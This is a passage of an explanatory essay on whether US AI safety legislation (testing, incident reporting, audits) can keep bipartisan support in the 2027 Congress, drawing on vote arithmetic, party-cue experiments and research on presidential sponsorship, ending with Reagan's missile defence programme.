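# Whether AI safety policy can stay bipartisan when its advocates are tied to particular politicians

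## What cross-party support means and why AI safety law needs it

AI safety policy consists of the laws, executive orders and government agencies a country uses to try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One example is testing before release, in which a developer or a government laboratory checks whether a new model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Incident reporting rules require a company to notify an authority when one of its systems causes harm or slips out of control. Rules on outside audits require an independent body to examine whether a company's safety measures exist and work. Such rules fall mostly on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models.

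In the United States, these ideas have supporters in both parties but have not yet become general federal law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals before Congress, and reports that there is no clear consensus on which of them could reach a final bill.

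When people learn about a policy, they usually also learn who wants it. A policy's sponsor is the politician, administration, company or donor whom the public identifies with it. (Congress uses the word more narrowly, for the member who introduces a bill.) If the sponsor is associated with one party, the other party's voters and politicians may turn against the policy because of its sponsor. That would be a serious problem for AI safety, because a federal AI safety law cannot pass in the next few years without votes from both Republicans and Democrats.

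### Voters, legislators and votes

Cross-party support means substantial backing from both main parties, which Americans call "bipartisan" support. They apply the word to opinion polls, groups of legislators and votes in Congress, and a policy often has bipartisan support in one of these senses but not in another.

To measure cross-party support among voters, pollsters ask each party's supporters the same question about a policy and compare the shares in favour. The difference between Democrats and Republicans, in percentage points, is the partisan gap. A figure for the whole public can hide this gap. In a September 2026 poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. If the country had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and nobody else, that figure could come from bipartisan agreement, with 64% in each party, or from a partisan split, with 90% in one and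 38% in the other. Worry about speed also doesn't amount to support for any particular rule. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That result is even further from a policy question, because it measures how much voters cared about the issue and not what they wanted done.

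AI safety was bipartisan among legislators in late 2026, judging by what members said, whom they worked with and which bills they supported. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties. In November, two Democrats and a Republican became the chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which had more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But signing a bill or joining a caucus is easy, and neither obliges members to vote for a final text over the objections of their own leaders.

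Recorded votes are the strictest test of cross-party support, and some votes on AI have been lopsided. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also covers the electricity costs of data centres. Neither vote was on requiring testing, reporting or audits. A senator could have opposed the ban on state laws because she wanted strict AI rules, or because she thought Washington should not interfere with her state.

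So broad agreement among the public and many legislators can still fail to produce a law. One reason is that congressional leaders control which bills get a vote. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued in September 2026 that several AI bills already had enough support and that the obstacle was "very much a leadership issue"; the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had largely deferred to the White House. Beyer was speaking as a partisan, and nobody can check his count without a vote. But AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), which quotes him, gives two precedents. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly, and a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 report on AI led to little. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

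Another reason is that people who agree on a goal can still disagree about the text of a bill. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have disagreed over preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft would have overridden state rules for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in July covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after her party had won the House, Trahan proposed that stricter state laws should survive. Obernolte had not accepted the change by the end of the month, and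 Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. She could probably pass the bill without Republican support in the new House, but probably not in the Senate.

### The votes a federal law needs

A bill has to pass both houses of Congress in the same words. Each house passes bills by simple majority, but the Senate must first end debate, which takes 60 of its 100 senators (a step called cloture). Senators can hold a bill up indefinitely by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. In practice, 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026). If both houses pass the bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and two thirds of each house can override a veto.

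Democrats won both houses in November 2026. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, with three races undecided in late November. Democrats will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The table compares those seats with the votes each step requires when every member votes.

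| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | at least 259 | none |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing the Senate | 51 | 56 | none |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | at least 259 | 28 to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An AI safety law therefore needs either four Republican senators and Trump's signature, or eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives willing to defy him. Eleven is a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate. These figures are minimums because they assume that no Democrat defects. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist interviewed in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), doubts that all Democrats will vote together.

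The ways round the 60-vote rule are of limited help to AI safety. A procedure called reconciliation lets budget bills pass the Senate with 51 votes, but it strictly limits what they may contain beyond taxes and spending. Requiring companies to test models or admit auditors is regulation, so it would probably not qualify. Legislators can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress feels bound to pass. The proposal then doesn't need 60 votes of its own, but it does need the negotiators' consent. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill in this way.

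Democrats could also abolish or weaken the 60-vote rule by a simple majority. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has not committed either way. Even if they did, the president could veto the bills they passed, so Mesa expects no real fight over the rule before the 2028 election. A smaller proposal from Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, would keep the rule in general but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. It needs 67 votes to take effect.

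Passing a law then depends on the president and a fairly small number of Republicans. In September 2026, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes him telling the New York Times after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", and he added that he was open to good ideas. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests in AP's December report that Democrats might try to match their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. AP lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. Testing, incident reporting and audits are not among them, so supporters of those measures would have to offer something in exchange for them in a deal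 based on the framework.

The New Republic's opinion essay *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that three Republican senators might help end debate on a Democratic bill but a fourth will not, because whoever supplies the sixtieth vote invites a well-funded challenger from the right in the next primary, the election in which a party picks its candidate. Its argument concerns health subsidies and the minimum wage, on which the parties have long disagreed. Party positions on AI safety looked less settled in September. John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a measure that would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down. But the argument about the primary would carry over to AI if Republican voters came to see safety rules as something Democrats want, and a sponsor's identity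 could then lose a bill votes.

### Executive orders and statutes

A president can act without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. But a later president can cancel it with another order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after returning to office, AP notes. Trump's successor can likewise disband the Justice Department task force that Trump set up in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. An order can also use only the powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the president, so it works better for directing agencies than for placing new duties on companies.

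Voluntary promises bind companies even less. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but a company can dismiss the auditors without breaking any law.

A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, and a repeal has to pass both houses and get past the president, just as the original law did. The 60-vote rule that makes an AI safety law hard to pass would mostly help its advocates once it was in force. A hostile administration could still weaken the law by leaving posts empty, seeking smaller budgets for the agency in charge or enforcing it slackly, so even a statute depends on some continuing goodwill from both parties.

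### Disagreement, dislike and the question of cause

Two parties can divide over a policy because of ideological disagreement, meaning that they want different things. For example, one legislator may think compulsory audits would catch dangerous models, while another thinks they would burden small companies and protect large ones. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's people. It leads a legislator or voter to resist the audit rule because of who is asking for it.

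Objections to a bill's content and objections to its sponsor are hard to tell apart in a real vote, because a politician who rejects a bill out of dislike for its sponsor will usually cite a problem with its content. But they need different remedies. Someone who objects to the cost of audits may accept a bill that exempts small firms, whoever wrote it. Someone who objects to the sponsor is unlikely to be swayed by a new clause, but might be by a new sponsor. Distrust can also be reasonable. If a bill gives an agency wide discretion, it makes sense to ask who will run the agency.

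A politician who sponsors a safety measure may divide the parties over it, or may only reveal a division that was coming anyway. Suppose a Democratic president adopts a measure and Republican support for it falls by half over the next two years. One explanation is that the president's sponsorship caused the drop, and the same measure would have kept its Republican support under a neutral sponsor. Another is that Republicans would have turned against it whoever proposed it. They had supported it while it was vague and nobody was paying attention, but once the details were filled in, they noticed that it meant federal regulation, that business groups disliked it and that it might slow the United States in its competition with China.

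Timing alone cannot show whether a partisan split came from a politician's name or from the policy itself, because politicians don't pick causes at random. A president is likely to adopt a policy his own side already favours, and to do so just when it becomes concrete. Early agreement also doesn't prove that a later split was avoidable. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, May 2024) described AI as dividing Washington into optimists and sceptics about regulation, with members of both parties on each side. Klobuchar and Thune, who had not been able to agree on competition rules for technology companies, had a joint AI bill. Obernolte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren both argued for strengthening existing agencies over creating a new one. On the first account, this was a bipartisan coalition that somebody later spoiled. But Mehlman and Perault also described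 an earlier phase of technology policy, over privacy and equal treatment of internet traffic, in which left and right split along familiar lines about regulation, and they warned that the new alliances might not last.

Better evidence would come from cases in which the sponsor changes and the policy stays the same. Researchers can create such cases in a survey experiment by showing randomly chosen groups of voters the same proposal with different names attached. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the names. Researchers can't randomly assign sponsors to bills in Congress, so the nearest substitute is to compare how members vote on similar measures with and without a president behind them, and to see whether opposition fades once the sponsor has gone. The answer may differ between the two settings because a senator who breaks with his party to provide the sixtieth vote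 may lose his seat, whereas a voter risks nothing by taking a party leader's word for a policy.

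## How voters take positions from party leaders

Few voters will read a rule on AI audits or incident reporting. Most who form an opinion of one will do so from a headline or a short clip. They will learn little about the rule but a lot about who is behind it. A party cue is information people use to form their own view of a policy, based on whether a party or its leader supports or opposes it.

### From a leader's statement to a voter's answer

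The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people receive political messages, accept some of them, and sample from those they have accepted when asked for an opinion. Suppose a Democratic president announces that frontier developers must admit outside auditors, and a Republican leader calls the plan red tape. Reporters cover both statements, and most outlets shorten them to a sentence or two. A voter receives a message if she comes across it and understands it. People who follow politics closely receive many such messages, while those who don't may never learn that the president spoke.

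After receiving a message, a voter accepts or rejects it. Zaller argued that people resist messages that clash with their values and loyalties, but only when they know enough to notice the clash. A Republican who knows that compulsory audits are a Democratic president's idea has a reason to reject the argument for them, whereas one who hears the same argument without learning whose it is may well accept it. The arguments a voter accepts stay in her memory as reasons for or against audits.

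According to Zaller, most people answer a pollster by sampling from whichever reasons come to mind, rather than by reporting a settled opinion. Recent reasons come to mind most easily. A voter can therefore favour audits in March and oppose them in May because a different leader was in the news, without having thought much about audits in between.

The chance that a message changes a voter's mind is the chance that she receives it times the chance that she then accepts it. People who follow politics closely hear nearly all of the opposing party's messages but reject most of them, while people who ignore politics might accept those messages but rarely hear them. As a result, voters in between are often the easiest to persuade.

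Zaller's model also predicts that the most attentive voters in both parties will support a policy most when both parties' leaders back it, and will split furthest when the leaders split, because they have heard their own side's case and know to distrust the other. Polls that show Democrats and Republicans agreeing about AI audits while their leaders say little on the subject are therefore a poor guide to opinion after a public fight.

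A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may have adopted his position, or she may vote Republican because she already held it. To distinguish between these explanations, Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used data from repeated interviews with the same people. Lenz found little sign that people who learned where the candidates stood then moved towards the one they agreed with, as they would have if they chose politicians by their policies. More often, they stayed with the candidate they already preferred and changed their own view to match his.

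Votes in Congress can have a similar influence. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites a study by Hill and Huber in which people learned how each party had voted on a bill and then shifted their views towards those of their own party's legislators. A party-line vote on AI audits could therefore widen the partisan divide among the public.

### Changing the name and keeping the policy

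Unlike Lenz, experimenters can control what their subjects hear. The best-known experiment on party cues is in *Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Cohen. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare and gave each what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read about a generous programme that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh one that paid $250 a month and cut families off after a year and a half. In half the reports, 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and only 10% of Republicans supported the proposal. In the rest, Cohen swapped the percentages.

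The students rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Once the students knew where the parties stood, liberals did not measurably prefer the generous programme, and conservatives did not measurably prefer the harsh one.

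In a second study by Cohen, with 54 liberals, those who read the proposals without party labels rated the generous programme 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. With labels attached, liberals preferred a harsh programme backed by Democrats (5.00) to a generous one backed by Republicans (3.20). Cohen also tested 31 conservatives, who preferred the harsh programme when no party was mentioned but the generous one when told that Republicans supported it.

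Conservatives who saw the party labels reported reading as closely as those who did not, and they remembered about as many details, which suggests that the labels did not make students stop reading. Cohen's explanation is that a cue changes what people take the policy to be. A Republican who learns that his party supports a job training scheme thinks of the skills it teaches, but if he learns that his party opposes it, he thinks of the money it gives away. A fourth study supported this explanation, since the party's position changed both the facts that participants assumed about a policy and the moral values they saw in it.

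The students also denied that their party had influenced them. When asked what had shaped their attitude, again on a seven-point scale, they rated their own philosophy of government at 5.88, the details of the proposal at 5.71 and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. So a voter who rejects AI audits because of who sponsored them may sincerely believe that her reason is the cost, and asking her to explain her view will not reveal the sponsor's influence.

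Cohen probably found much larger effects than he would have in the wider public. He picked students with strong partisan views, and the first study had only about nine people in each combination of ideology, policy and party label. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the proposal, so some students may have responded to the arguments. When he removed the quotations and told 29 liberals only the percentages, the party cue still had an effect, but a weaker one. Support for the generous programme was 4.07 among those who learned that Democrats opposed it and 5.20 among the rest.

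Party and ideology usually align, so it is hard to tell loyal Republicans from committed conservatives. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, tried to separate the two by using Donald Trump, who had taken both conservative and liberal positions. They could attach his name to either kind of policy and use statements he had really made. A committed conservative should follow him only when his position is conservative. But many people followed Trump whether his position was conservative or liberal, especially strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives.

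In Zaller's model, people with little political knowledge are hard to reach because they rarely receive political messages. In an experiment everybody receives the message, so Barber and Pope's result shows how these voters respond once they hear from Trump. Fewer of them would hear from him in ordinary life.

The finding that Trump's followers would go with him in a liberal direction matters at least as much for AI safety policy as the finding that they would go with him in a conservative one. Compulsory audits are a form of federal regulation, which Republicans often oppose. If the result holds for AI policy, Trump could get many Republican voters to accept audits by endorsing them, which would make it safer for Republican senators to vote for audits.

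### Whether the opposing leader repels more than one's own attracts

Cohen told his students where both parties stood, so his results cannot show how much they were following their own party and how much they were reacting against the other. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested these effects separately with survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election. He asked about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. One randomly chosen group read only a description of the policy. A second group also learned that Obama supported it, and a third that McCain did.

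Nicholson's own summary for general readers, the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014), reports that neither candidate won over his own party's supporters. Republicans who learned of McCain's endorsement were no more favourable than Republicans who did not, and Democrats responded to Obama's endorsement in the same way. The endorsements did have an effect on the other side. Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy when McCain backed it, and Republicans when Obama did. (One possible reason for the missing attraction is that supporters had already picked up their own candidate's position from the campaign, so that the experiment told them nothing new.)

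This goes beyond what Zaller's model would predict. In the model, a voter who rejects the other side's message keeps her position, and she moves away from that message only if she also accepts a contrary one from her own side. The Democrats in Nicholson's experiment moved away from McCain's position without reading anything from Obama. Some may have disliked McCain and opposed the policy because he supported it. Others may have reasoned that a policy McCain liked probably contained things they would not like, which is a sensible inference for someone who knows little else about it. The experiment shows that the name caused the change, but not whether voters were acting on dislike or inference.

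Two economic experiments show more fully who influences whom. For the working paper *Uncertain Signals* (2025), Ma and Miles told 964 volunteers in March 2023 about an imaginary free trade agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. One seventh got no cue. The others were told that most Republicans in Congress, most Democrats, or most members of both parties supported or opposed the agreement. The cues named no individual politicians because Ma and Miles wanted to keep feelings about particular leaders from affecting the answers.

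The party cues that had a detectable effect all lowered support for the agreement. When people learned that their own party opposed it, the share in favour was 22 percentage points lower than among people who got no cue. Opposition from both parties lowered it by 15 points, and support from the opposing party lowered it by about 10. (The paper's text also labels the 10-point figure as own-party opposition, evidently by mistake.) Support from one's own party, support from both parties and opposition from the other party made no detectable difference.

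Support for the agreement was already around 80%, which left little room for a rise and could explain the pattern. But Ma and Miles also asked whether the agreement would benefit the respondents, their communities and the country, and those answers started lower and still did not improve with a favourable cue. They suggest that negative cues make people anxious about being among the losers from trade, because the gains are spread thinly over the whole economy while the losses fall hard on particular places. Consistent with this, people who had received a negative cue from one party were more likely to open links to further information after the survey.

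These figures suggest that a sponsor reduces the other party's support for a policy partly by endorsing it, but more by provoking that party's leaders to oppose it. Learning that the opposing party wanted the agreement reduced support by about 10 points, while learning that one's own party opposed it reduced support by more than twice as much. A Democratic president's endorsement of AI audits may therefore turn fewer Republican voters against them than Republican leaders' attacks on him would. If those leaders stayed quiet, the loss of support might remain modest.

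Ma and Miles give a real-world example, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the 2020 treaty that replaced it, which they describe as remarkably similar in content and aims. Trump had campaigned against the old agreement, and in a 2017 poll 39% of Americans said it had been bad for the country. In 2020, after his administration had renegotiated it, 13% expected the new one to do harm. The comparison is only suggestive, because different pollsters asked the questions three years apart, and one asked about past effects while the other asked about expected ones. But it is consistent with the experiments, in which people judged much the same policy differently depending on who backed it.

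### An invented example

Opinion shifts of this size can divide the parties over a policy while leaving its overall popularity about the same. In a hypothetical electorate, 40% of voters belong to party A, 40% to party B and 20% to neither, and 60% of each group supports compulsory audits of frontier developers. The leader of party A then endorses the audits.

| Group | Share of voters | Support before | Support after |
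|---|---|---|---|
| Party A (the leader's party) | 40% | 60% | 66% |
| Party B (the opposing party) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Neither party | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| All voters | 100% | 60% | 58.4% |

Total support falls by only 1.6 points, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect, but the partisan gap grows from 0 to 16 points. In the total, party A's gain (40% of 6 points, or 2.4) partly offsets party B's loss (40% of 10 points, or 4), whereas the gap is the gain and the loss added together. A senator from party B would see that his own voters, a clear majority of whom had supported audits, were now evenly split.

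The 10-point drop in party B matches the effect Ma and Miles measured for support from the opposing party. The 6-point rise in party A may be too high, since neither Nicholson nor Ma and Miles found such a rise. If party A didn't move at all, total support would be 56% and the gap 10 points. In the trade experiment, opposition from a party's own leaders lowered support by 22 points. If party B's leaders opposed audits and had the same effect, support there would be 38%. With party A at 66%, the gap would be 28 points, though 53.6% of all voters would still favour audits.

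### How long the influence lasts

Most experiments on party cues measure opinion minutes after people read the cue, so the effect might fade within hours. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, surveyed their respondents again three days later. They asked American adults five policy questions, including whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve and whether the country should spend more on foreign aid. On each question, a randomly chosen part of the sample also saw Trump's and Obama's positions, which were always opposed, beside pictures of their faces. In all, 773 people completed both surveys.

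The cues immediately moved people about half a point towards their own side's leader on a seven-point scale. In Cohen's second study, party labels moved liberal students about a point and a half compared with reading the proposals unlabelled, roughly three times as far. Tappin and Hewitt's *Appendix* gives the cues' immediate effect as 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), falling to 0.13 after three days. For a yes-or-no question with support near 60%, that would be very roughly 13 percentage points at first and 6 later.

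So about half the influence survived, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 84%. Tappin and Hewitt could rule out that people had merely remembered and repeated their earlier answers. The first survey didn't ask a random subset of participants for their opinions, and three days later the cue's influence was no weaker on them than on the others.

By contrast, when Alexander Coppock repeated Nicholson's experiment, he found an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations that had disappeared ten days later, as Tappin and Hewitt report. It may have disappeared because the wait was longer or because the effect was smaller to begin with. The initial effects may have differed because Trump was probably a more divisive figure than McCain, and because Tappin and Hewitt deliberately chose questions on which earlier research had found sizeable cue effects.

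A single endorsement that nobody repeats would probably do little lasting harm to cross-party support. If the effects in the invented example halved, party A would stand at 63% and party B at 55%, and the gap would shrink to 8 points. But politicians repeat themselves, and so do partisan broadcasters and social media accounts. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that regular exposure tops the influence up with little effort on the voter's part. A president who mentions AI safety once and a president who makes it his signature cause may therefore have quite different effects. (Coverage of climate change offers a longer record of repeated cues, which a later section takes up.)

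### Whether arguments still work against a leader

The best evidence that a policy's merits still matter after party leaders have spoken comes from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, although the experiments so far could suggest otherwise. They wrote 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 current policy issues and tested them on American partisans in a large survey experiment. If loyalty makes people dismiss arguments their leader rejects, a message should persuade them less when they know that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, holds the opposite view. The experiment tested whether it did.

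Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that an argument didn't lose any meaningful amount of its persuasive force when people learned that their party's leader disagreed with it. According to Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, people treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. The pattern held across a wide range of issues and different demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reproduced the main results and found that they held up under additional checks.

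This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's claim that party labels eliminated the influence of a policy's content. The results may differ partly because the experiments varied different things. Cohen changed the terms of a welfare programme and left students to judge them, whereas Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave people explicit reasons to change their minds. Cohen's students were also few and unusually partisan. The later experiment deserves more weight on whether arguments still persuade people after a leader has spoken, because it tested that question directly, on many issues, and has held up under an independent check.

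People in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's study still moved towards their leader's position, so it does not show that cues are weak. Arguments moved them about as much as they would have without the cue. In the invented example, suppose that a good case for audits adds 5 points in every group after party A's leader has endorsed them. Support would rise to 71% in party A, 55% in party B and 65% among the remaining voters. Total support would rise to 63.4%, but the gap between the parties would still be 16 points. To close it, advocates would need arguments that work especially well on party B's voters, or a change in what those voters hear from their own leaders.

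The experiment also favored arguments more than ordinary politics would, because participants learned their leader's position without the reasons and talking points that partisan media usually supply with it. But arguments may last longer than cues. Tappin and Hewitt cite an experiment in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their initial effect up to a month later. People have to read such pieces to be persuaded by them, however, while a leader's position reaches people who are barely paying attention.

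### When voters rely on cues less

Party leaders move opinion more on some issues than on others. Cohen expected cues to work mainly on policies whose merits and moral meaning are open to interpretation. A party leader would struggle to change how people understand abortion or the death penalty, because they settled that for themselves long ago. The leader could much more easily present an outside audit of an AI company as a safety inspection or as a burden on small firms.

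Personal stakes seem to matter too. In July 2023, Ma and Miles ran a second experiment, asking 974 volunteers about a trade agreement with Japan, an income tax cut for households earning less than $100,000, and a bill to let employers hire workers aged 14 and older without a permit. This time, everyone who received a cue learned where both parties stood. Support for the trade agreement fell among people whose own party opposed it while the other supported it. No cue had a detectable effect on support for the tax cut or the youth employment bill.

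Ma and Miles think this is because people know which side of the $100,000 line they are on, and because they judge youth employment by their own moral principles. Few can work out how a trade agreement will affect them, so they look to the parties. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group had about 200 people, too few to rule out modest effects on taxes or youth employment. Everyone also answered the trade questions first, and the cues may have had less influence on answers about the second and third policies.

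In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy also weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not on its own. They were testing the old idea that people use party cues as a shortcut when they know little or can't be bothered to think. If that idea is right, both should weaken the influence of cues.

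Cohen's results agree with the part about effort, since his students read carefully and followed their party anyway. They fit the part about information less well. His students were given detailed terms, including dollar amounts, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as readily as the others. So information probably reduces a party's influence without reliably overcoming it. A campaign to explain AI audits to voters would need to say what the rules require, because urging people to think for themselves would probably not be enough.

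Cohen, Nicholson, and Ma and Miles tested cues on subjects such as welfare, immigration and trade, so applying these findings to AI safety policy requires an inference. Of those subjects, trade agreements look most like AI safety rules. Both are technical, few people know what is in them, and people can't easily predict how either will affect them. This is a reason to expect cues on testing, incident reporting and audits to have a fairly strong effect.

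Strong feelings about AI might limit how far voters follow party leaders, but a general worry about AI is less likely to determine their view of audits than a personal stake would be. People have a more direct stake in electricity prices, which they see on their own bills. A voter could well defy her party's leader over a data centre near her home and still take his word on whether outside auditors should examine the models running inside it.

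## How a president's sponsorship divides Congress

Members of Congress have staff to tell them what is in a bill, so they rely less than voters do on a party leader's name to judge it. They still have a reason to care whose bill it is, because when a president gets credit for a law, his party tends to benefit at the next election and the other party may suffer. Frances Lee (2008) argued in *Dividers, not uniters* that this electoral stake pushes the parties further apart on whatever a president champions than they would be if he stayed out of it.

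Suppose a Republican president proposes sending astronauts to Mars. Democrats have no settled view about Mars, but they have a reason to oppose the plan. If it passes, the president looks effective and Republicans running for re-election share the credit, while a Democrat who voted for it gets little in return. If it fails, the president looks weak. Republicans have the opposite incentive, and some who think Mars is a waste of money will vote for the plan anyway. The parties can therefore split over a question that neither liberal nor conservative principles answer.

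The Democrats in this example needn't dislike the president or object to the plan, so Lee's argument adds electoral competition to disagreement and dislike, the two causes of division described earlier. The incentive to oppose is probably stronger now that few members represent places where the other party's president is popular. When Joe Biden took office, only 14 House Republicans represented districts he had won, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*.

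### The size of the effect

Lee tested the argument on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, under Ronald Reagan, both Bushes and Bill Clinton. A standard measure of party difference on a vote is the gap between the percentages of Republicans and Democrats voting yes. It runs from 0, when the parties vote alike, to 100, when every Republican opposes every Democrat. A cruder measure counts party-line votes, in which most Republicans oppose most Democrats.

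Presidents often talk about subjects such as taxes, on which the parties would disagree anyway, so simply comparing presidential initiatives with everything else would exaggerate the president's influence. Lee controlled for the subject of each vote and analysed the ideologically divisive ones separately. The parties were still farther apart on items from the president's agenda than on other items.

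Ezra Klein reported the size of the effect in a 2012 New Yorker article on Lee's book, *Beyond Ideology* (2009). Nearly 4,000 of about 8,600 Senate votes were on matters like the Mars mission, where senators had little ideological guidance. About a third of those votes split along party lines when the president was not involved, and more than half did when he was. The parties usually split on ideological matters anyway, and the president's involvement widened the split.

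Presidents might still have picked subjects that were about to divide the parties. *Beyond Ideology* has an appendix on whether party conflict over a topic makes presidents more likely to take it up. But even if it doesn't, presidents may favour divisive measures within a topic. A president's space proposal may cost far more than the routine space bills Congress passes every year, and some senators will object to the cost. Controlling for a vote's subject cannot fully remove this problem.

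Baker (2016), in *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support*, used more than 6,000 votes from 1971 to 2010 to compare members of the two parties whose voting records were otherwise identical. On the priorities in a president's State of the Union speech, members of the opposing party were about 6% less likely to support his position than their counterparts in his own party. Part of that gap may come from the president's own party rallying to him. Even if all of it came from the opposition, a bill would lose fewer than three votes among 44 opposing senators. That loss is small for most bills, but it matters when a bill needs only four votes from the other party.

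The gap was about 12% larger on the issues presidents emphasized most than on those they emphasized least. Baker found this extra division only under divided government, when the president's party does not control both houses, which will be the case from January 2027. If the pattern holds, a campaign by Donald Trump for AI audits would make it politically harder for Democrats to vote with him, even though many of them want audits.

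Baker found that the effect had stayed roughly constant for forty years. Alexander and Jacobs (2023), in *Presidential Partisanship and Legislative Cooperation in the U.S. Senate, 1993-2021*, found that opposition to presidents' positions had grown, even after they controlled for other signs of polarisation. They studied later years and used another measure, so both findings could be right. The link was strongest among opposition senators at risk of losing their seats, perhaps because they have the most to lose if the president's party does well. Republicans also resisted Democratic presidents more than Democrats resisted Republican ones, which suggests that an AI safety bill would lose more support with a Democratic sponsor than with a Republican one.

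### Missile defence under Reagan and Clinton

On 23 March 1983, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to stop Soviet missiles in flight. His research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Missile defence had not always split Congress neatly by party. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, approved a limited system in 1967, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, revised it. In August 1969 the Senate tied 50 to 50 on a proposal to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the system's favour. Democrats were more likely to oppose the system, but many senators crossed party lines. John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, helped lead the opposition, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was one of the system's main defenders. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve Nixon's treaty with the Soviet Union limiting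 missile defences.

The parties had begun to move apart before Reagan's speech. The 1980 Republican platform called for vigorous research on an anti-missile system, and by 1983 the Pentagon was spending about a billion dollars a year on work that Reagan's programme later absorbed. So Reagan took up a cause his party already favoured and made it much larger and better known.

The day after Reagan's speech, Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked what he called "reckless Star Wars schemes". Journalists adopted the name, which made the programme sound like science fiction and suited a president who had been a film actor. Congress kept funding the programme but gave less than Reagan requested, including about $2.75 billion of the $3.7 billion he wanted for 1986.

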